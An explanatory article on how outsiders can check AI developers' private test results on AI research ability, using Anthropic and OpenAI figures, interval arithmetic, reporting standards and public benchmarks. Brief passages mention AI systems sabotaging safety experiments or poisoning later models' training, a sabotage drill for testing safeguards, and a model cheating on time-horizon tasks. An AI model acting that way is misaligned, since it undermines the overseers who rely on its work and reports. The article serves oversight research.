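# Checking AI developers' private test results on AI research ability from outside

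## What developers report from private tests of AI research ability

AI research is the work of building better AI systems. It includes engineering (writing code, operating the computers, finding out why a training run crashed), running experiments, and choosing what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now give much of this work to the models and measure how well the models do it.

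Some of that measuring relies on internal task suites, which are sets of test tasks that a developer builds, often from its own confidential work, and does not publish. In one task, which Anthropic gives to each new version of its model Claude, Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model. It has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score is the factor by which the program got faster. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how far AI already speeds up the company's own work, gives the score and roughly this description of the task, but does not include the program.

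### Why developers test for it

Public tests used to be more useful for measuring AI research ability, but models now score at or near the ceiling on several of them. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a reported bug in a real open-source codebase, scores rose from the low single digits to near the ceiling in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the ceiling fifteen months later. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a test can't distinguish between them. Anthropic also objects that public scores don't measure how much models speed up AI development inside a company, a limitation that would apply even to a new benchmark.

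People outside these companies have reason to care because a model that does AI research well could help build a better model, which could then do the research better still. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an essay that proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, describes the worries. Dangerous capabilities might arrive before the defences against them. AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later systems without anyone noticing. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer employees who could object to what it does.

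Developers have tied some of their obligations to AI research ability. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Task suites measure success rates or running times, so someone, usually the developer, has to argue from those results to a rate of progress. The developer also writes the threshold and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's published argument about the dangers of its models, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes made by August.

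### Anthropic's training-code test

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the training program run about 3 times as fast, on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns in a footnote against misreading the 52 figure. The size of the speed-up depends on how much slack the starting code contained, so sloppy code allows a huge multiple and well-tuned code allows almost none. Anthropic also cautions against treating the figure as a speed-up of real training. It considers the results informative for comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same starting code.

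Even a real 52-fold gain on one step of research would speed up the whole by much less. Anthropic brings in Amdahl's law here, a rule from computing about how the slow parts of a process cap its overall pace. If a step takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If code optimisation took half of a researcher's time, a 3-fold speedup in that step would make their work 1.5 times as fast overall. A 52-fold speedup would make it just under 2 times as fast, and no further gain in that step could more than double the overall speed. Anthropic reports a similar bottleneck among its own staff, who now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

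Anthropic has disclosed the design of the test, average results and a human figure for comparison. The essay leaves out the starting code, the correctness checks, the spread between attempts and the computing power allowed. It also leaves out how many people, if any, Anthropic timed to get the human figure, and how long Mythos Preview worked. Without the model's working time, the comparison with a person's four to eight hours is hard to interpret.

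A less famous test in the same essay shows how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic then ran the test on 127 other moments when the human's move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic reported both results honestly, but a reader who had seen only the 64% could not have guessed the 20%.

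Anthropic also asks its staff how much AI helps them. Such answers are less reliable evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models and reviews developers' evidence, found that one small staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which sorts the research work already going on in the company by how much of it AI does, rather than testing Claude on set problems. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* sets out its levels. At AL0 AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it works with no human involved.

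Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the work is at AL3, one level below the work counted in the headline 26%. The line between "large chunks under close direction" and "most of the task under supervision" is a matter of judgement, so a slightly more generous rater could raise the 26% considerably without any change in what Claude does. Anthropic used its own models as the raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged both the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

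The wording also becomes less precise when others repeat it. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" the work, which leaves out the human supervision in the definition of AL4.

Alongside the index, Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that around 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. The records of the rated work remain inside the company, so an outsider who doubts that a particular job belongs at AL4 can't examine it.

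### OpenAI's automated research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it declared the goal met, "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as an AI system that "can carry out" clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

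The most relevant of those measurements uses real requests that OpenAI's researchers make of their coding agents. An AI classifier checks the sessions to determine whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed and reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several of these groups. It also reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

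That last figure fits poorly with the claim but doesn't contradict it, because the definition includes human direction and an intern may still need correcting on a day's work. But "can carry out" could mean succeeding anywhere from one time in ten to nine times in ten, and OpenAI doesn't say what success rate would count as reaching the goal.

The selection of tasks matters here too. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could establish what happened, and it dropped sessions with an uncertain outcome. This is sensible, but it tends to exclude work where success is hard to define and research judgement matters most. OpenAI's own breakdown of agent use also suggests that the results cover little of this work, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

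In a figure that got more attention, the same post reported that OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour in its research organisation by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a failed approach still count as a full workday.

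OpenAI disclosed its definitions, an outline of its methods, the trends and its rules for excluding data. It did not release the tasks or session records, or give an error rate for the classifier that the success figures depend on. It calls the measurements preliminary and says it will balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information.

### Why the tasks stay secret

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason these tests are kept private, because a task taken from real research reveals some of that research. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two to three days. The problem would make an excellent test, but to let outsiders run it, Anthropic would have to give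 them a working copy of part of its training system, and a rival would learn a lot from that.

Published tests also risk contamination. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, so a published task and any solutions people post can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. A developer can also deliberately tune a model towards a known test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models from many developers, added private test sets to its index in September and gave hidden tasks more weight "to prevent gaming".

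This second argument is weaker for an internal task suite. Artificial Analysis hides its tasks from the developers whose models it ranks, but a developer with an internal suite holds the tasks itself and has both the means and a motive to tune a model towards them. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of public training data, but it doesn't protect outsiders from tuning by the company that reports the score.

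In November 2026 METR published an investigation conducted inside Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting detail. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is serious but convenient, because a company would also want to withhold these details for commercial reasons.

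These are all reasons not to publish the tasks, but they are much weaker reasons not to show them to a few people who must keep them confidential. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests sharing the most sensitive metrics confidentially with governments and third-party auditors.

### Which way a developer would want the number to fall

A developer has a reason to hope that its model scores low on tests of AI research ability. If the model stays below a capability threshold, the developer avoids the safeguards that the threshold would bring, which can restrict its work. A threshold for cyberattack skills had this effect at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, its most advanced model at the time, might have reached the critical level for these skills in its safety policy, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports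 that the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, although total use hardly changed because researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

Developers can also benefit from reporting a high number, because investors may take it as a sign that the company will pull ahead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and in its amended prospectus it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. On 10 November it filed a further amendment stating that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document of test results and safety findings that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic had written that it did not consider this model to have met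 the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

High numbers can also serve a political case, because faster reported progress makes a call for caution sound stronger. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as the company published its figures on research acceleration.

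None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted a figure. Anthropic volunteered the warning about its 52, and OpenAI volunteered how often its agents need help. But the same company can want a low score in a system card and a high one in a prospectus, so outsiders can't correct for these pressures by marking every score down a little. Unless they know which pressure was stronger, they can't tell whether to adjust a score up or down.

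## Breaking a reported result into claims that can be checked

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model "solved 41% of our internal research tasks". It concludes that the model is below a capability threshold, which the company has set at 50%. An outsider can't check that sentence in one go, because it bundles together several claims that need different evidence:

- The developer fixed the set of tasks before the test.
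- The tasks represent the research that people at the company really do.
- The model tested is the one in use, including by the company's own staff.
- The developer tested it at full strength.
- The scoring was right.
- The developer reported every run.
- The score supports the conclusion.

### How far each claim can move the score

Say the suite has 120 tasks and the model solved 49 of them, which is 40.8%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar work, luck in the draw gives the score a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, with $p = 49/120$ and $n = 120$, is

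$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.408 \pm 0.088$$

or roughly 32% to 50%. The score is below the threshold, but the top of the interval touches it. This formula puts the top at 49.6%, while a more conservative one (the exact binomial interval) puts it at 50.2%. If the policy required the whole interval to lie below 50%, the choice of formula would decide the outcome.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. If they came from 30 projects, four from each, and the model always solved all four or none, the suite would provide only as much information as 30 unrelated tasks, and the interval would run from about 23% to 58%.

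Suppose the developer looks through the 71 failures after the test, decides that 20 of those tasks were broken, and drops them. The score becomes 49 out of 100, with an interval from about 39% to 59%. Two more exclusions would bring the score up to the threshold, although the model hasn't changed.

A developer that wanted a low score could drop successes instead. If it removed ten solved tasks because the model might have seen the answers in training, the score would fall to 39 out of 110, or 35%, and the whole interval would be well below 50%. Either exclusion could be honest, since test sets do contain broken and leaked tasks, but in each case the developer checked only the failures or only the successes. A fairer procedure is to have someone who hasn't seen the results inspect all 120 tasks, and then to publish the score with and without the exclusions.

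The mix of tasks matters just as much. Suppose the model solved 44 of 80 engineering tasks and 5 of 40 tasks about choosing what to try next. If researchers split their time equally between the two kinds of work, a score weighted to match would be 34%. If they spent 90% of their time on engineering, it would be 51%.

The remaining claims about the test can also carry the result to the threshold or past it:

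- **Strength.** If a second attempt at each failed task solved 14 more, the score would be 52.5%.
- **Scoring.** If an expert found that the grader had wrongly rejected 11 correct solutions, it would be exactly 50%.
- **Runs.** If the developer ran the suite three times under different instructions and got 41%, 47% and 52%, a reader who saw only the first figure would have no idea that the threshold was in doubt.

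Testing the wrong version is harder to correct for, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. An older version will usually be weaker than the one staff now use. But a version with safeguards sometimes scores higher than one without them, even though safeguards might be expected to lower scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI model card in which this happened on two tests.

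### Which checks can test which claims

| Claim | Checks that can test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Task set fixed in advance | A cryptographic commitment (a short published string that fixes a secret file); a dated copy held by an outsider | Whether the tasks are any good |
| Tasks represent the real work | Confidential reading of the tasks; comparison with work records inside the company | How to weight different kinds of work |
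| Tested model is the one in use | Outside testing of the model in use; a secure enclave or proof that ties the score to one model | Whether staff also use a stronger model |
| Tested at full strength | Fresh attempts by a third-party evaluator or government institute to get a better score | Methods that nobody tried |
| Scoring was right | Regrading a sample under confidentiality; a zero-knowledge proof that the scoring program ran correctly | After a proof alone, whether the program rewards the right things |
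| Every run reported | Inspection of computing logs; legal penalties for misleading reports | Runs missing from the logs |
| Score supports the conclusion | Review of the developer's argument; public benchmarks; investigation of the actual pace of research | How much evidence is enough |

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and applying independent methods. An assessor who confirms a result examines how the developer ran the test and whether the conclusions follow. Without running a new test, the assessor can find dropped tasks or missing runs. Confirmation is much less useful for finding out whether the model could have scored higher, because a developer can keep complete records of a test even if it made little effort to get the model's best performance. To find that out, someone other than the developer has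 to try to get a higher score.

### What published standards ask for

Two published standards apply to the 41% in different ways. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 criteria for developers' published reports on their models. The team revised it after feedback from 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. A reader gives a report one point, half a point or no points on each criterion.

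Much of the checklist applies to the claims above. Developers should give the number of tasks they used and, if they used only part of a longer test, explain how they chose that part. They should publish an example task, redacted if necessary, and say whether it is typical. They should identify the version they tested and, if they didn't test the released version, estimate how the two differ. They should also describe the tools, instructions and computing limits. If an AI model did the grading, they should name it and report how often it agreed with human graders. This last item matters for AI research figures because Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of the company's research, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders favour models from their own family.

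The checklist is weaker on unreported runs. For full credit, a developer must state how many runs the published statistics are based on, so one that made eight runs but averaged only five of them could truthfully write "five". Another criterion partly addresses this by requiring results under other major test conditions, or a statement that no such testing took place.

STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing points if an independent party vouches for them and the developer states that it has shown them to that party. A developer could therefore meet much of the standard without publishing its internal task suite. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test.

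STREAM also doesn't yet cover AI research. Version 1 applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though it says that extending it to AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers the period to November of that year, still describes STREAM as "currently focused on chemical and biological weapons". The criteria on versions, runs and grading would carry over easily. Showing that the tasks are representative would be harder, because an outsider may learn very little from a heavily redacted piece of confidential research.

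AEF-1, the second standard, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, and sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters. It refuses funding that depends on the results, chooses its own methods and controls its own write-up. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't make it remove an unfavourable finding. It states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

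SecureBio shares some of its tasks with nobody outside and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, those tasks may have leaked or a developer may have tuned the model towards them. This practice would also suit internal task suites well.

These conditions aren't specific to biology, so an evaluator could apply them to AI research tests. But AEF-1 is a standard for outsiders who test a developer's system, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. It doesn't govern a test that a developer runs on its own model with its own tasks. STREAM covers developers' own tests, but not tests of AI research ability, so neither standard covers the 41% result.

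Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's list, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes closer to covering both. It counts developers among the evaluators and asks them to document their methods, the configuration tested and the uncertainty in their results. It also lets them withhold details whose release would "undermine evaluation validity", and a developer could argue that this applies to every task in a private suite.

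### From a task score to a rate of progress

Even if the first six claims hold, the conclusion may not follow, because the 41% is a share of tasks, while a threshold like Anthropic's is about the pace of progress.

If 60 of every 100 hours of research work go to the kinds of task in the suite, and the model does 41% of that work, it saves about 24.5 hours. If people spend a tenth of the original time checking each attempt, the checking takes 6 hours, so they finish the same work about 1.2 times as fast. With a perfect score, they would finish it about 2.2 times as fast.

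That calculation assumes that the solved tasks are as long as the failed ones. If the 49 solved tasks would have taken a person two hours each and the 71 failed tasks eight hours each, the model has solved 41% of the tasks but done only 15% of the work. Subtracting the time people spend checking the model's work leaves almost no saving. Saving people's time also doesn't shorten the wait for computing power to run experiments.

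A score per task can also understate how much a model adds to a company's research. The company can run thousands of copies of the model at once, including on ideas that no employee would have had time to try, and the score doesn't measure that.

A developer can say in advance what a score would mean. Under STREAM, it should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the ability in question, and whether it chose them before or after the test. If the suite's tasks are clearer and easier to check than real research, failing most of them at full strength is good evidence that the model can't do the real work, while passing most of them is much weaker evidence that it can. A developer that sets a threshold of 50% needs this kind of argument to show that the number isn't arbitrary.

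### Measures other than task scores

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) accept that tests of AI research ability can give early warning, but doubt that the scores show how much work AI has taken over. Real research has vaguer goals and messier feedback than a test, and current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. Most also test the model alone, although people may use it as a collaborator. The remedy closest to testing is to give the same tasks to people, AI systems and teams of both, and compare the results.

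Most of their 14 metrics look at the company itself. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for AI research}}{\text{total spending on AI research}} \times 100$$

If AI systems replace human work, a company's capital share should rise, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends \$6 billion on computing and \$2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it then doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86% without any automation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the share alongside a breakdown of what the computing is used for. Growth in computing used to run AI agents inside the company would be a better sign of automation than growth in computing used for training.

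Another metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort their screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI-generated work. A large shift towards directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, and it would come from real work. But the software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and staff may object to the monitoring.

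Several metrics concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand the research and can control it. In one, testers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled copy of the company's research environment, and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. In another, the company randomly samples AI-generated work and records the defects, how serious they were and when someone found them. The company would also log real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and survey staff about AI's part in major decisions such as launching a training run. Rising defects and a growing role for AI in those decisions would be more worrying together than either trend alone.

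These measures would help an outsider interpret the 41% score. If the score rose to 70% over a year while researchers' time and the company's spending hardly changed, the test suite would probably be a poor guide to the real work.

Metrics of AI research automation would often come late, since most of them record automation that has already happened. They can also mislead if a single human task slows everything else down. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly all its research but still depends on people for high-level direction. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

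The company would also collect most of this data itself, and it would have the same motives to slant the data as it has with test scores. Chan and colleagues propose that outside organisations corroborate the figures, or collect some directly by surveying staff with the same method at every company.

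## Comparing a developer's claim with public benchmarks and replications

An outsider can compare a private score with public test results without asking the developer for anything. If a public test resembles the private tasks, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. If a developer claims that progress has sped up, public scores should usually rise faster too.

### Public tests of research engineering

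A proxy benchmark is a public test that stands in for a private one. Several of them cover the engineering side of AI research:

- RE-Bench sets seven machine-learning engineering problems and compares AI agents with human experts working under time limits.
- MLE-bench enters the agent in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and ranks it against the human entrants.
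- PaperBench asks the agent to rebuild the results of published papers from scratch.
- PostTrainBench (2026) gives the agent a small language model and a fixed time in which to improve it by further training.
- MLS-Bench (2026) asks for a better method, such as an improved training algorithm, and compares it with the work of human experts. The agent may change only a small part of the code.

Some of these public tests are now too easy for the best models. RE-Bench is one of three sets of tasks behind METR's time horizon, the most widely used public measure of how well models handle long tasks. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the easiest tasks take a person a few seconds, while most experts need up to eight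 hours to make progress on RE-Bench's problems.

The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

By the summer of 2026, leading models had reached the limit of what METR's time-horizon tests could measure. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, and it considered none of them robust. It concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

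A public benchmark works best as a proxy when its task is nearly the same as the private one. The public benchmark closest to Anthropic's training-code test is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which agents try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents run by the company Prime Intellect have beaten its human baseline. This makes it easier to believe that Claude can beat a person at speeding up training code, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's 52-fold figure, because the two tests start from different code.

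A private score and a public one are comparable only if the model also received the same help in both tests. According to PostTrainBench's leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. A private score could be lower just because nobody prompted the model this way.

Nearly all of these tests give the agent a fixed metric to improve, so they can't show whether it would have chosen a good research question, or noticed that an approach was hopeless and started again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to address this weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

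### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of credit to run itself, separate computing resources for experiments, and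 access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches.

They rejected both results. The personas paper got 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the data-change paper got 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up quickly. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration on the personas question but settled on a method after five. It discarded six approaches to the other question in the first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. Viet Nguyen, one of the Toronto authors, called this inference "a huge leap".

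A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts many times and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but the reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both agents finished with more than half of the \$3,000 unspent.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make a paper look better.

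In a repeat of the data-change question using OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways, though it did find a suitable real dataset. It spent its whole \$3,000 budget in just over two days.

This is good evidence about these two models, but two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team's leaders disclosed that they already doubted runaway self-improvement was imminent. The agents also had to write a paper, so an agent that found nothing couldn't simply say so.

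The result would contradict a claim that either model could run a research project alone, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern, because OpenAI's definition has people directing the work. The result is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that its models rarely improved on a researcher's next step when that step was strong.

The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited the public Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. An outside replication could cover only a weaker model.

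### How a capabilities index works

A capabilities index combines many tests into one score per model, so it can still compare models that score near the maximum on some of those tests. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from exam design. Each model gets an ability $\theta$. Each test gets a difficulty $b$ and a number $a$ for how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

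$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for individual questions in a mathematics index, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. With $a=1$, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and the score rises to 88% at two units, 95% at three and 98% at four. Near the top, a real gain in ability hardly changes the score, so a saturated test adds almost nothing to the comparison.

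Epoch's software finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best reproduce the known scores. It can place two models on the same scale even if they were never run on the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch's index, the AECI, which probably includes internal benchmarks. Todd couldn't get a clear account of how the two differ, he writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's.

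Todd had also heard that Anthropic had assigned the 130 to the wrong model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch puts at 134.3. If so, and if GPT-5 stayed at 150, every gap between models would be about 27% larger on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's. A 10-point lead over GPT-5 on Epoch's index would be almost 13 points on Anthropic's. Comparing the two indices point for point would be misleading, but the ratio between two rates on the same index would not change, because both rates would be larger by the same 27%.

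### Computing acceleration from public scores

Acceleration is that kind of ratio:

$$A = \frac{\text{points gained per year recently}}{\text{points gained per year earlier}}$$

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with 150 points. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI gave it 167. The gain was 17 points in 1.07 years, or about 16 a year. The line Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated the pace since April 2024 at about 15. Dividing 16 by either rate gives an acceleration factor of about 1.1.

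Epoch's figure of 14 points a year is an imperfect baseline because it includes models from 2026. From OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6 points) to GPT-5, scores rose 14.8 points a year, which still gives an acceleration of only 1.07. Epoch's trend line, extended to Astra's release date, predicts 165.3 points, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171, so Astra's score is unremarkable by that measure.

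An earlier baseline gives a very different answer. Epoch found that the frontier gained only about 8 points a year before April 2024, and recent progress is double that rate. A claim that AI progress is "twice as fast" may therefore be right for 2026 compared with 2023 but wrong compared with 2025.

### The same calculation for Anthropic alone

A change at one company may not show up in the industry's frontier, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with Anthropic's released models in Epoch's table. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 points in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 at the end of September 2025, a rise of 12.9 points a year. A line fitted to all the models that set a new Anthropic record in that period gives 13.2 points a year. The rate after that depends heavily on the end point and the models included.

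| Later period | Points a year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 18.0 | 1.4 |
| Line through new Anthropic records, November 2025 to June 2026 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| The same line without Fable 5 | 14.3 | 1.1 |

Anthropic's public models seem to have improved about 1.4 times as fast since autumn 2025 as they did before, but most of the evidence comes from a single model, Fable 5. Epoch's 90% interval for its score runs from 159 to 166 points. Its public results are also unusually hard to interpret because it refused some test questions, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of them instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top with those substitute answers and dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures.

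The industry figure of 1.1 and the Anthropic figure of 1.4 are compatible, because Anthropic was catching up. In August 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was 5.6 points below Epoch's line for the frontier, or about five months behind. Fable 5 was level with the line in June 2026. A company can close such a gap by using AI to speed up its research, by doing an unusually large training run, or by adopting methods that rivals found first, and public scores can't separate these causes.

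### What public scores leave out

METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 in its investigation inside Anthropic, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is much higher than the 1.1 for the industry and clearly above the rough estimate of 1.4 for Anthropic's public models.

Part of the gap comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump in the spring of 2026 and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

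A later release doesn't necessarily fill the gap. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested a version of one of these models that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic later released.

The figures aren't strictly comparable for other reasons too. METR used Anthropic's index, which has a different mix of tests, and compared progress since October 2025 with Anthropic's earlier pace. An outsider can match the company and the dates, as in the table above, but not the models or the tests. So neither the 1.9 nor Epoch's figures can be used to disprove the other.

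Both indices may also overstate how general the progress is. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four public measures and found it in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. These three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so it could have missed a change. Still, a private suite of easily scored tasks could agree with the public indices while neither reflected slower progress on other kinds of task.

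### Sceptical readings of the trend

In the spring of 2026, the writer Ramez Naam challenged claims that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. Naam converted the scores to Epoch's scale, where Mythos scored around 161 points, close to the existing trend.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* replied that the conversion might contain errors, since the score for Claude 3 Opus looked wrong. It also noted in Naam's favor that Anthropic may tune its models more towards its own internal benchmarks. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that Naam's chart used Anthropic's data. The chart was a new reading of that data, so it couldn't serve as an independent check on it.

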